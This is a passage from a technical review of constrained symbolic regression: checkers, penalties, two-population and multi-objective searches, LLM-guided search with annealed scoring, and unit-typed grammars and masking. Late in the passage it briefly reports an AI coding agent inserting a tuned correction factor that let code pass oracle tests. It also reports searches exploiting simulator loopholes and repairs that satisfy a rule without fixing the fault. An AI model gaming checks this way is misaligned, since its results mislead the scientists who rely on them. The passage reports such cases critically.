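The right-hand side is at least 1, which proves that the cubic always increases. Interval arithmetic on the left-hand side over [0, 2] gives [−2, 6], so it would reject the cubic. The sum-of-squares method can also fail to verify good models when polynomials have several inputs, because some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares.

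The same idea can be used during fitting. Shape-constrained polynomial regression chooses the coefficients and the squares together. The combined problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck, so standard software can solve it without random search. However, the resulting polynomials can be long. In the experiments by Kronberger and colleagues, a good fit sometimes needed degree eight. A full polynomial of that degree in five inputs has 1,287 terms, while their genetic programs could use at most 50 nodes. Such a long model is of little use to someone who wants a short, readable law, even if it provably obeys every rule.

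### Noisy measurements

A candidate equation contains no noise, so a program can compute its slope exactly even when the data are poor. Noise can affect the result when the checker evaluates the candidate at measured inputs or compares it with measured outputs. Xiao and colleagues therefore use statistical checks on their noisy aluminium and oscillator data.

Statistical checks avoid rejecting a good model because of a few bad measurements, but they also let real faults through. Suppose a checker fits a straight line to a candidate's predictions and requires the line to rise. On [0, 2], the curve x − 0.3x² passes because its best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4. The test does not detect that the curve peaks at x = 1.67 and then falls, though this end of the range matters most for predictions beyond x = 2. By x = 3.4 the curve's predictions are negative.

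### The region of the check

The same thing can happen with an exact check if it covers too small a region. Testing a model only at the training inputs gives little evidence about its behaviour beyond them. PG-SR's printed checker for *E. coli* examines one set of input values at a time. If those values come only from training data with no temperature above 100°C, the checker never applies its rule for higher temperatures.

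Kronberger and colleagues set the range of each input from prior knowledge, as did Haider and colleagues in their 2021 extrapolation tests. One test function has two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and its value falls as either input approaches zero and rises again afterwards. The training points came from the central part, where both inputs were between −2 and 2, but the constraints applied to the full square. The central part makes up 16% of the area, so checking the constraints only there would have left the other 84% unconstrained.

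The region over which a constraint is checked can also be too large. On many surfaces, more gas sticks as pressure rises. The BET isotherm, a well-founded formula for gas that builds up in several layers, satisfies this rule below the pressure where the gas becomes a liquid, but goes to infinity at that pressure. A check over all positive pressures rejects the formula because of conditions it was never meant to describe. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* advises researchers to consider where each constraint should apply as well as which constraints to include.

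A larger region makes a rule harder to check, even when the rule holds everywhere. If x runs from 0 to 100, interval arithmetic puts the numerator for the gas equation between −99 and 101, and the checker has to split the range into 100 pieces instead of two before it accepts the equation. Sampling never rejects the equation, although its points are spread more thinly. This may partly explain why *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression* (Haider, De França and colleagues, 2022) found that sampling worked better for predictions outside the training range, while interval arithmetic did better on very noisy data.

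## Using the result of the check to steer the search

A candidate that fails its check may still contain most of a good equation. For example, an early candidate for *E. coli* growth might have the right response to nutrient and temperature but leave out the population, so that it predicts growth where there are no bacteria. Multiplying it by the population would fix it. If the search discards this candidate, it loses the correct temperature response too, but if it keeps too many like it, it may spend the whole run on unusable equations.

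Three invented equations help to compare the options.

| Equation | NMSE on training data | Degree of violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 |

### Rejecting violators

Kronberger and colleagues' tree-based genetic programming algorithm checks the constraints first and gives any equation that violates one an NMSE of 1, the worst score it allows. It calculates the real error only for equations that pass. B therefore ranks first, and A and C tie behind it.

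Giving all violators the same score is a problem when feasible equations are rare. The program picks parents from random groups of five. If 10% of the population is feasible, 59% of those groups contain only violators, and the choice among them is random. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) describes a related method that scores violators only by how many constraints they satisfy. On one test problem, the method's first generation contained no feasible candidates, and a separate evolutionary search had to supply the starting population.

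Rejection can also narrow the search too early, because the first few feasible equations and their descendants come to dominate the population. Kronberger and colleagues found that their constrained searches often fitted worse. They list rapid loss of diversity, slow convergence and wrong rejections by interval arithmetic as possible reasons, but did not separate these causes. Some of their constrained runs on friction data ended with an equation that always predicts the same value, which satisfies any rule that friction must never rise with pressure.

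A skeleton can also fail because of its constants. Least-squares fitting ignores the constraints, so the best-fitting constants may break a rule that slightly different ones would satisfy. PG-SR, the system with the *E. coli* checker, therefore refits a failed candidate from new starting values up to ten times. Refitting helps only if the fit has more than one optimum. For a skeleton such as a + bx, every restart gives the same constants.

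### Lowering their score

A penalty keeps violators in the competition at a disadvantage. In its simplest form the program minimises

NMSE + r × violation

where r is the penalty factor. With r = 0.1, A scores 0.07 and beats B, which scores 0.10. With r = 0.2, A scores 0.12 and loses. At r = 1, A scores 0.52 and falls behind even C, at 0.40.

Coello Coello recommends keeping the penalty just above the level at which an equation that violates a constraint would beat one that satisfies it. For A and B that level is 0.16, but it depends on equations that the search has not yet found. If the penalty is too low, the search spends much of its time on equations that violate the constraint, and if it is too high, the search settles in the first feasible region it reaches and cannot pass through infeasible equations to a better one.

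Tuning the penalty factors is harder with several constraints, because violations are measured in different units and each constraint may need its own factor. One method in Coello Coello's survey sets separate factors for different levels of violation, and needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels each. Counting violated constraints is simpler, but the survey cites earlier work in which penalties based on distance from feasibility did better.

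Other methods change the penalty during the run. One multiplies the violation by (0.5t)² at generation t, which gives a factor of 25 at generation 10 and 2,500 at generation 100. In some tests it settled on infeasible solutions, or on feasible ones far from the best. Annealing methods, named after the slow cooling of metal, raise the penalty as a "temperature" falls. In one, the factor rises from 0.5 to 500,000 in tenfold steps, and Coello Coello calls the method extremely sensitive to this schedule. Adaptive methods respond to the search. One lowers the factor if the best candidate was feasible in each of the last several generations and raises it if the best candidate was infeasible in all of them. The user still has to choose the number of generations and the size of each change.

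### Keeping violators in their own population

*On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2008) avoids the penalty factor by keeping feasible candidates and violators in separate populations, so A is never compared with B. Feasible candidates compete only on the main objective, which for an equation is its fit, while violators compete only on how little they violate the constraints, so C beats A. The program checks each offspring and puts it in the matching population, whichever population its parents came from.

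The method can start with no feasible candidates. Kimbrough and colleagues mention a problem on which the first feasible candidate appeared after more than 2,500 generations. They also followed a typical run on a standard numerical problem, with 50 candidates in each population. Over the last 100 of 5,000 generations, the infeasible candidates still produced about three feasible offspring per generation. These offspring tend to be near the boundary of the feasible region, where the best solution to a constrained problem often lies.

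For equations, this last advantage is less certain. The gas formula x/(1 + x) has a slope of at least 0.11 on [0, 2], so it satisfies its rule by a clear margin. When the best solution is well inside the feasible region, Kimbrough and colleagues expect the second population mainly to slow the search, and good solutions near the boundary might mislead it. Running two populations also doubles the work per generation. Kronberger and colleagues still chose this method for one of their algorithms because it needs no penalty tuning and no special mutation operators.

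Here the search ignores how well candidates that violate the constraint fit the data. A fits the data fifteen times as well as C, but the search may discard A before it can reuse any part of it.

### Treating each violation as an objective

A search can also treat error and constraint violation separately without splitting the population. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* makes the error and each constraint separate objectives, so it needs no penalty factors and never adds violations in different units. One equation dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B both stay on the Pareto front.

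Comparing equations this way becomes less informative as constraints are added. One of the test problems, a formula for scattered light with six inputs, has seven constraints and therefore eight objectives. If the objectives were unrelated, one of two random equations would dominate the other half the time with two objectives, but less than 1% of the time with eight. Most of the population would then look equally good. NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective algorithm, works well with up to three objectives, and its successor NSGA-III is designed for more. NSGA-III was faster on all nine problems with reported run times, by margins from under 1% to 43%, but its median run times still ranged from 23 to 75 minutes.

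The final front can still contain equations like A. Someone who needs a compliant model has to discard them, and the feasible equations that remain may fit poorly.

### PG-SR's three stages

PG-SR combines several of these ideas in a search led by a language model. Xiao and colleagues divide it into warm-up, evolution and refinement.

The warm-up starts with a statistical report on the training data, covering the range of each variable, correlations and signs of nonlinearity. The language model uses the report to write 100 skeletons, five per call. An optimiser fits their constants, and the program keeps every skeleton, including those that break constraints. If too few satisfy the constraints, the language model tries to repair the failures. According to the paper's text, this happens only if no skeleton passes, but the listed settings require at least ten passes and allow up to 40 repair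 attempts. The program then divides the equations among ten "islands", separate groups like PySR's populations.

The evolution stage follows LLM-SR's loop. To choose the two examples for each prompt, the program picks an island at random, groups the island's equations into clusters of equal error, and favours high-scoring clusters. Within a cluster, it prefers short equations and, if any are feasible, uses only those. The prompt also includes lessons from earlier attempts. A run ends after 10,000 candidates.

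Refinement runs through almost the whole search, starting after 1% of the budget and repeating every 100 candidates. The program takes the best equation on each island and looks for patterns in its errors, such as a range of temperatures where its predictions are consistently too low. It then finds stored equations with similar errors and shows the language model how earlier changes improved them. The language model proposes refined versions and summarises what worked and what failed, and these summaries become the lessons in later prompts.

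A complete run takes about 10 hours on a workstation. It uses nearly 18 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which cost about $4.70 with GPT-4o-mini.

### Annealed scoring

The scores that decide which equations serve as examples come from a rule called Prior-Annealed Constrained Evaluation, or PACE. It starts with S, a candidate's negative mean squared error, and rescales it within the island:

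S̃ = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

The best-fitting equation on the island gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A feasible candidate then scores

(1 − β) + 2βS̃

With the default β = 0.6, this runs from 0.4 for the worst fit to 1.6 for the best. A violator scores

σ(t) · [(1 − β) + 2βS̃] − δ(t)

Here t is the fraction of the budget already used. The factor σ shrinks the violators' scores towards zero, and δ moves them all down. Both depend on a curve φ that rises from 0 to 1 over the run:

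φ(t) = (Bᵗ − 1) / (B − 1)

σ(t) = max(0, 1 − ηφ(t))

δ(t) = αφ(t)

The defaults are B = 60, η = 1 and α = 1.2. Because B is large, φ rises slowly at first and is 0.11 halfway through. With these values, the best-fitting violator scores 1.6 − 2.8φ and the worst-fitting one scores 0.4 − 1.6φ.

| Budget used | φ | Best-fitting violator | Worst-fitting violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
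| 50% | 0.11 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 64% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| 100% | 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

A feasible candidate of middling fit (S̃ = 0.5) scores 1.0 throughout the search. The best violator starts well above that score and drops below it at about 64% of the budget, or 6,400 candidates. At about 80%, it also drops below the worst feasible candidate, which scores 0.4. Every violator scores −1.2 at the end.

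The search shifts more abruptly than the scores do, because the program picks each cluster with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ). Since τ starts at 0.1, a lead of 0.6 makes a cluster about 400 times as likely to be picked. The best violator starts with that lead over the middling feasible candidate. Halfway through the budget, the violator is about 16 times as likely to be picked, and by 80% of the budget, the feasible candidate is more than 400 times as likely to be picked.

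These percentages also depend on the other equations on the island, because one very bad equation stretches the scale. Suppose the worst equation has a mean squared error of 100, the best violator 0.01 and a feasible candidate 1. The feasible candidate then scores 1.588, almost the maximum, and overtakes the violator after about 5% of the budget. PACE would then come much closer to rejecting violators outright, unless the program removed such outliers first.

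PACE preserves the order of the violators until the end of the run. It multiplies all their scores by the same positive number and subtracts the same amount, so a violator that fits better still scores higher. Rejection loses this order because it gives all violators the same score or discards them. If A, B and C formed an island, A would lead for the first half of the run and B afterwards. A would stay ahead of C until the two tied at the end.

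Xiao and colleagues argue that equations that violate a constraint but fit the data well can serve as stepping stones. For example, if the *E. coli* candidate without a population term appears in a prompt, the language model can copy its temperature curve into an equation that includes the population. When Xiao and colleagues replaced annealing with rejection, predictions for new conditions got worse. In principle, though, stepping stones matter more in genetic programming, where each mutation changes only part of an equation, than with a language model, which can rewrite the whole equation at once.

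PG-SR's checker returns only pass or fail, so an equation that narrowly breaks one rule scores the same as one that badly breaks five if both fit the data equally well. PACE keeps accurate equations that break rules available, but it does not score them higher for coming closer to passing, so the prompts have to guide the search towards equations that obey the rules.

### Returning the failure to the proposer

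A program can also try to repair a candidate that violates a constraint instead of scoring it. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* warns that repair procedures are often hard to define and that results depend heavily on their design. Language models make repair easier to set up because they can work from a description of the fault.

PG-SR's repair prompt contains the failed equation, the reason it failed, the constraints and a suggested fix. It also includes up to three good examples and three earlier failed repairs, which should keep the language model from repeating mistakes. The printed *E. coli* checker returns only true or false, so the working version must report more.

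*Execution-Grounded Agents*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies the idea to scientific code. It uses an oracle, a trusted program that runs the code and reports crashes, numerical errors beyond a tolerance, and broken physical rules. The method generates several versions of the code and continues from the one whose report is most informative. This raised the pass rate of the language model Llama-3.1-70b from 58% to 84% on 50 scientific coding tasks.

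Trying several versions at once uses more resources per round than repeatedly repairing one, so the paper examines when it is worthwhile. The spread of scores among the versions predicted this, but the kind of failure did not. If all the versions score about the same, the program has little basis for choosing between them.

Repair can also make an equation pass a rule without correcting the underlying fault. A language model told that growth must stop above 100°C can add an if-statement that returns zero there. The equation then passes the rule on lethal heat, even if growth still rises all the way to 100°C. In that case, it also has the single peak that another rule requires.

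*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) is a case study of an AI agent writing cosmology software under a physicist's supervision. The code contained a correction factor of 0.27 that had no physical basis. The code still passed every oracle test, with errors below 1%, because the factor had been tuned to the same cosmological settings that the tests used. Setting the factor to zero pushed the errors above 1% and revealed that it had been compensating for a fault in the model's structure. The paper recommends testing at several other settings and automatically setting each tuned factor to an extreme value.

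A search sometimes finds a loophole that nobody thought to forbid. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search for solar-panel designs reached extremely high scores with tiers that floated in mid-air and shapes that exploited the optics simulator's coarse steps. The team used a coding agent to find these tricks and patch the scoring function or the simulator, then ran the search again. *Physics-Audited Agentic Discovery in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) instead fixes the scoring program before the search and checks each trained model separately against written physical requirements. This keeps scores comparable throughout the search, but it cannot rule out every trick.

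### Training the proposer on the results

PG-SR never updates its language model, so any feedback from a failed check has to fit in the next prompt. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the results of physical checks to update the language model during the search, making it more likely to write equations that pass. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model on more than 160,000 equations, with rewards for physical consistency as well as accuracy.

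Both methods require access to the model's weights, which companies often do not release, and training adds computation to the search. A trained model can still produce an equation that breaks a rule, so the program must still check every candidate.

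## Generating only candidates that obey the constraint

A program that builds equations one symbol at a time can exclude any symbol that would break a rule. The search then never fits constants to an equation it would have to discard, and there is no penalty to tune. This works only for rules that the program can check on an unfinished equation, the best-known being that units must be consistent.

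### Carrying units up the tree

Brence (2024), in *Probabilistic Grammar-Based Equation Discovery*, writes units as lists of exponents. With metres first and seconds second, a distance is (1, 0), a time (0, 1), a speed (1, −1) and an acceleration (1, −2). Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, use seven exponents, one for each base unit, and give every operation a rule:

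| Operation | Requirement | Exponents of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A + B, A − B | A and B have the same units | Same as A |
| A × B | None | Exponents of A plus those of B |
| A / B | None | Exponents of A minus those of B |
| A², √A | None | Exponents of A doubled or halved |
| sin A, cos A, exp A, log A | A has no units | All zero |

A ball thrown downwards with speed v₀ and acceleration a falls a distance v₀t + ½at² in time t. The program starts at the bottom of the tree and adds the powers of length and time. v₀ × t gives (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), and a × t² gives (1, −2) + (0, 2) = (1, 0). Both terms are distances, so the program allows the plus sign. In v₀t + ½at, the second term is a speed, (1, −1), so the program blocks the sum whatever the data look like. It allows the incorrect formula v₀t − 3at², because a unit check can't detect a wrong sign or a wrong plain number.

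The rule can also block a true law. A ball dropped near the Earth's surface falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds, where 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity. If the program treats all free constants as unitless, as Boussif and colleagues do, and requires the result to be a distance, it rejects every formula whose only variable is t. The user then has to supply the acceleration as a quantity with its own units. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) instead lets the user define free constants with fixed units and fits only their values.

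### Grammars with types

A grammar is a list of rewriting rules. An expression E can become E + E, E × E or a variable, for example, and the program applies such rules until no E is left. To add units, the programmer gives each E a type that records its powers of metres and seconds. E(1, 0), which is any expression measured in metres, can become E(1, 0) + E(1, 0) or E(1, −1) × E(0, 1). No rule turns it into a distance plus a speed, so the grammar cannot produce v₀t + ½at.

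The list of types has to be finite, so it can leave out units that are needed only in intermediate steps. Brence shows that a grammar with types for only metres, seconds and metres per second squared cannot build at² by multiplying by t twice, because a × t is a speed and the grammar has no type for speeds. Adding such intermediate units to the list solves the problem. Genetic programming can use typed grammars too, if mutation and crossover replace a branch only with another of the same type.

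Brence first tried a grammar without units, drawing 100,000 random expressions for each of 100 textbook physics equations, and recovered about 37 of the equations. Adding unit types to the grammar made the results comparable to those of the leading programs.

*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) extends the types beyond units. Its system, SYMLANG, tags each placeholder with its units, its parity (odd, even or neither) and its invariance class, which records the symmetries it must respect. An odd placeholder can become the sum of two odd ones or the product of an odd and an even one. It cannot become a cosine or an even power unless that term is multiplied by an odd factor. If the law must not change when the whole system rotates, the grammar supplies lengths and dot products of vectors as building blocks, but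 not the vectors' separate coordinates.

Baig and Gillani report that the tags removed an average of 71.3% of expression trees before any fitting, across 133 simulated systems and trees up to 12 levels deep. This shrinks the set of trees by a factor of about 3.5, in line with the 4.2-fold increase in run time when they removed the grammar. Tenachi and colleagues assume about 15 choices for every symbol, so one extra symbol can enlarge the search space by more than the tags shrink it.

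It is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from the unit rules. Baig and Gillani credit them with most of it, but SYMLANG first divides each variable by a typical size, which removes its units. The rules would then allow a rescaled distance to be added to a rescaled time. They can exclude expressions only if the grammar keeps a record of the original units.

It is also doubtful whether SYMLANG's grammar is a hard constraint throughout. A seven-billion-parameter language model writes 2,000 skeletons per problem. During its training, proposals that broke the grammar earned no reward. This training makes violations rarer but does not prevent them, and the published algorithm has no separate step that rejects them.

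### Deciding whether a symmetry holds

If the grammar imposes a symmetry that the true law lacks, the search cannot find the law. SYMLANG relies on the user to name the relevant symmetries but tests two of them on the data.

To test for time dependence, the method checks whether including time improves the fit on withheld stretches of data. If it doesn't, the method removes t from the available symbols. This test could miss a weak driving force hidden in noise, and the grammar would then be unable to express that force.

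The parity test is meant to detect laws with f(−x) = −f(x), such as a spring that pulls equally hard in both directions. It calculates

r = ‖y(−t) + y(t)‖ / ‖y(t)‖

where y(t) is the measured position at time t, and imposes odd parity if r is below 0.05. But this compares positions before and after time zero, which is a different matter from the law. For a frictionless mass on a spring, the position follows sin t if the clock reads zero as the mass passes the centre, and r is 0. If the clock reads zero at full stretch, the position follows cos t and r is 2, though the spring is the same. The opposite error is worse. An object that moves at a steady 3 metres per second and passes x = 0 at time zero also has r = 0. Its law is dx/dt = 3, and a constant is even, so the test would impose odd parity and exclude the true law.

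In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) test the function for symmetry. They train a neural network to imitate the data, shift two inputs by the same amount and check whether the output changes. If the change is less than seven times the network's typical error, the program replaces the two inputs with their difference, so every later candidate has the symmetry. The network is reliable only where it had training data, so a symmetry that fails outside that range could still pass the test.

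### Masking the next symbol

Some programs use a neural network to write equations one symbol at a time. The network gives each available symbol a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and samples the next symbol from them. *Incorporating domain knowledge into neural-guided search via in situ priors and constraints* (Petersen, Santiago and Landajuela, 2021) forbids a symbol by adding minus infinity to its score, which makes its probability exactly zero.

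Tenachi and colleagues built physical symbolic optimisation (PhySO) around this idea. PhySO writes each operator before its inputs. Suppose it is looking for a speed and has v₀ + x/□ so far, where x is a distance and the blank □ must be a time. If the network's probabilities are 0.5 for x, 0.2 for v₀, 0.1 for cosine, 0.12 for t, 0.06 for division and 0.02 for addition, the mask removes the first three, and the rest are rescaled to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Division and addition remain because they can produce a time, as in x/v₀ and t + t. In a small example with six available symbols and at most five symbols per equation, they count 268 expressions without the unit rules and 6 with them.

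Masking can lead to dead ends. In a product □ × △, the first factor can have any units, because the second can compensate. The expression may then be one symbol short of its length limit and still need an area, when no variable is measured in square metres. Tenachi and colleagues report in a shorter paper, *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023), that the system discards about 90% of its expressions in the first few rounds of training because of such conflicts. The network therefore also has to learn the unit rules, so that it avoids dead ends that the mask detects too late.

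Boussif and colleagues' system, ERRLESS, writes inputs before the operators that act on them. For E = mc², it writes m, then c, then the square, then the multiplication sign. Once m and c are in place, ERRLESS can use their units to rule out a plus sign immediately. Many of the intermediate steps are also complete expressions that it could score.

On 116 textbook equations with 10% noise added, PhySO recovered the exact formula more than half the time, while each of the 17 other programs stayed below 20%. This is encouraging because an exactly recovered law also holds outside the training data. But the benchmark suits PhySO, since it gives the units of every quantity and treats constants of nature such as the speed of light as ordinary inputs. When comparing closeness of fit, Boussif and colleagues found that ERRLESS did better than PhySO but worse than two genetic programming systems that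 ignore units. The leading systems often produce equations with hundreds of constants.

Petersen and colleagues measured the effect of masking without any unit rules. On twelve standard problems, their restrictions raised the trained network's exact recovery rate from 57.5% to 84.2%. An untrained network improved from 14.2% to as much as 55.4%, almost matching the trained network without restrictions. A ban on nesting sines and cosines was enough by itself to raise the trained network's rate to 83.3%. That ban is more a preference for tidy formulas than knowledge about a particular system, so better recovery under a mask is not always evidence for domain knowledge.

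Many different formulas can also have the correct units. For one problem, the true law was ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, but ERRLESS ranked ρ₀/cos(v/c) highest. Both have the right units because v/c is dimensionless. They differ by about 1% at half the speed of light, but at 99% of it, the true law gives 7.1ρ₀ and the cosine formula gives 1.8ρ₀.

### Removing variables with dimensional analysis

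Units can also shrink the problem before the search begins. To predict the distance fallen by a ball that starts from rest, AI Feynman would look for exponents p and q that make aᵖtᵠ a distance. The metres require p = 1, and the seconds require −2p + q = 0, so q = 2. The law must be x = Cat², and the data only have to supply C = ½. With an initial speed v₀, one unitless combination remains, v₀/(at), and the law takes the form

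x/(at²) = F(v₀/(at))

The search now has to find a function F of one input instead of three; the true one is F(u) = u + ½. For the gravitational force between two bodies, the same procedure reduces nine inputs to six. AI Feynman solved all 100 of its textbook equations, while Eureqa, an earlier commercial program, solved 71.

Tenachi and colleagues object that converting every variable to a ratio discards information. The search may then try m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁, which subtracts a ratio of positions from a ratio of masses. PhySO's own rules also allow this subtraction, because neither ratio has units, and multiplying by Gm₁²/x₁² gives the result units of force. The difference is that this odd formula takes many symbols in the original variables, and PhySO favours short equations.

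Their other, stronger objection is that when AI Feynman fails on the unitless problem, it goes back to the original variables and no longer enforces the constraint. For a kinetic energy K, it returned arcsin(0.169e^(−3.142m + w)), which adds a mass m to a speed w inside an exponential.

Researchers still use both dimensional analysis and AI Feynman. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis* (2024) presents removing units as a first step for any symbolic regression program and tests it with PySR. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies AI Feynman to the Moon's motion. Earlier work had used the program to recover the orbit of Mars from the seventeenth-century Rudolphine tables.

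### Rules that appear only in the prompt

The prompt for *SymbolicLM* states the unit rules for sums and functions in words, and advises the language model to multiply and divide variables until the result has the target's units. The model can still add metres to seconds. Similarly, the model used by Kwon and colleagues sometimes wrote programs with varying outputs, although its prompt prohibited random numbers.

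A prompt can express knowledge that is hard to put into a grammar, for example that bacterial growth falls faster above its optimal temperature than below it. The model can also depart from the prompt when the data contradict it, which helps if the prompt is wrong. *InsightSR* (2026) describes a system without this flexibility. A language model guesses any missing units from the problem description, and PySR then treats the guesses as constraints for the whole search. If the language model assigns a mass the units of mass per second, the search may exclude the true law.

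### Rules that need the finished function

Chaudhuri's survey of methods that learn programs, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, distinguishes limits on a program's language from constraints on its behaviour. Both can steer learning towards programs that are more likely to work on new cases, but only the language limits are easy to apply while a program is still incomplete. HOUDINI, one of the surveyed systems, uses types to discard program structures before it trains any of their parts.

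According to Petersen and colleagues, masking requires that the program can work out the forbidden symbols from those already written, and that at least one symbol remains allowed. They note that this excludes rules about the finished function, such as limits on its values.

Some rules about values can still be enforced through an expression's form. For *E. coli*, the grammar can begin with b × E, where b is the population. Growth is then zero when b = 0, as long as E stays finite there.

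Monotonic responses are harder to guarantee. A grammar can ensure that a function rises by using only operations that preserve this property. For example, the sum of two rising functions rises, and so does the negative reciprocal of a positive rising function. These rules produce 1 − 1/(1 + x) for positive x, but not the same function written as x/(1 + x). A rule that allowed one rising function to be divided by another would also allow x/(1 + x²), which falls once x exceeds 1. The guarantee therefore excludes many valid expressions from the search, some of them shorter than the ones it allows.

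Constants add a further difficulty, because the program usually fits them after it has written the skeleton. The function x − c·sin(x) rises everywhere if c is between −1 and 1, and falls in places otherwise. Stability can also depend on a constant. Under dx/dt = cx, a small disturbance dies away if c is negative and grows if c is positive. Writing the law as −k²x ensures that the disturbance cannot grow, since k² cannot be negative. In PG-SR's chemical reaction, however, stability depends on the slope of the whole rate equation at the concentration where the rate is zero. Both the slope and that concentration depend on the fitted constants, so the program has to fit them before it can check the rule.

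## What a constraint can tell a model about unseen conditions

Checkers, penalties and grammars all change which equation a search returns, but the new equation doesn't necessarily predict better under conditions nobody has measured. Xiao and colleagues give a valid mathematical argument that constraints improve generalisation, but it applies to new data from the training conditions. A simpler argument extends to new conditions and also shows how a constraint can mislead.

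### A proof about the training conditions

Xiao and colleagues call an equation a pseudo-equation if it fits the data well but contradicts known science. Their formal definition is different: the error on the training data is near zero, while the expected error on new data from the same source is large. The gas formula x/(1 + x) shows how far apart the two definitions can be. Suppose a search trained on x from 0 to 2 returns

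x/(1 + x) + (x/4)²⁰

The extra term stays below a millionth on [0, 2], so no realistic measurement there would detect it. At x = 10 it is about 91 million, although the surface can hold at most 1 unit of gas. The equation contradicts known science, but it predicts new points on [0, 2] almost perfectly, so it does not meet the formal definition of a pseudo-equation.

The argument for constraints uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. Take N inputs x₁ to x_N and flip a coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Then find the function in the set H that best matches the coin flips, and average its score over all possible flips:

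C(H) = average of [ max over f in H of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2, and functions with values between 0 and 1 are enough to see it work.

| Coin flips at x = 1 and x = 2 | Best score, any function | Best score, functions that never fall |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The constraint lowers the complexity because a function that never falls cannot match a high value followed by a low one. Xiao and colleagues put C(H) into a standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

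error on new data ≤ training error + 2λC(H) + M√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here M is the largest possible loss, and λ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. A smaller C(H) gives a tighter bound.

Xiao and colleagues prove that constraints reduce C(H) by noting that the feasible functions are a subset of all the functions, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole. This is true of any restriction, sensible or not. In the two-point example, the opposite rule, that functions never rise, also gives 0.375, so it tightens the complexity term by the same amount. Xiao and colleagues assume that the true law satisfies the constraints, but their proof does not depend on it. The assumption matters for the other part of the bound, the training error, which may be impossible to make small if the search cannot reach the true law.

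The inequality also allows the two complexities to be equal. Xiao and colleagues expect a strict reduction in practice, because the excluded equations tend to be flexible ones that can follow noise. That is plausible for rules that apply within the training range. But a rule that applies only beyond x = 2 leaves the values at x = 1 and x = 2 free, so for a flexible set of functions the complexity stays at 0.5. A rule about unseen conditions may therefore do nothing for this bound, even if it is exactly what the scientist needs. (For short equations it may do something, because their behaviour beyond x = 2 depends on the same few constants as their behaviour below it.)

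The bound also requires fixing the set of functions before seeing the sample. Some of PG-SR's rules draw on the training data, so the tighter bound does not strictly apply to them.

The largest gap is that the bound assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover OOD error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound for a shifted test distribution, which needs an extra term called the discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in the set, between how much a pair disagrees on the training inputs and how much it disagrees on the test inputs. A constraint can shrink this term by removing pairs.

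A constraint may not rule out enough functions to limit the error under unseen conditions. Suppose the functions take values from 0 to 1, the training inputs lie in [0, 2], and the test input is x = 10. One function is zero everywhere, and another is zero up to x = 2 and then climbs to 1 by x = 10. They agree on all the training inputs and differ by 1 at the test input, the largest difference possible. Neither function ever decreases, so a constraint that functions must not decrease excludes neither of them. If the error bound is the largest difference at the test input between any two allowed functions that agree on the training inputs, it is still 1, which allows every possible error. The bound is this loose because it covers all such pairs, including pairs that are far from the measurements.

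In *From Specification to Architecture*, Hevapathige, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) apply the subset argument to neural networks. They propose a program that would turn a formal theory into a network unable to violate it. They conjecture that such networks will need fewer training examples, a claim that experiments could refute. They also predict that, on inputs outside the training range, these networks will keep obeying the theory better than networks trained with soft constraints. This is true by definition for a network that cannot violate the theory, but it doesn't establish whether the network's outputs are accurate.

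### Functions that agree with the data

Infinitely many functions can fit the same measurements but differ outside the training range, which is why Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation an ill-posed problem. More data from the same range cannot show which function is correct. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in physics, where separating models that an experiment cannot distinguish requires new measurements or strong prior assumptions.

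A constraint supplies such an assumption. *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2020) treats each piece of knowledge as the set of all functions that satisfy it, then searches the intersection of these sets for the function that best fits the data. How far a prediction at x = 10 can be trusted depends on how much the functions consistent with both the data and the constraints differ there.

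Suppose a scientist knows the gas curve exactly from x = 0 to x = 2, where it reaches 0.667, but does not know its equation.

| Knowledge beyond the data | Possible values at x = 3 | Possible values at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any |
| Never falls | 0.667 or more | 0.667 or more |
| Never falls, never exceeds 1 | 0.667 to 1 | 0.667 to 1 |
| Also bends downwards (concave) | 0.667 to 0.778 | 0.667 to 1 |
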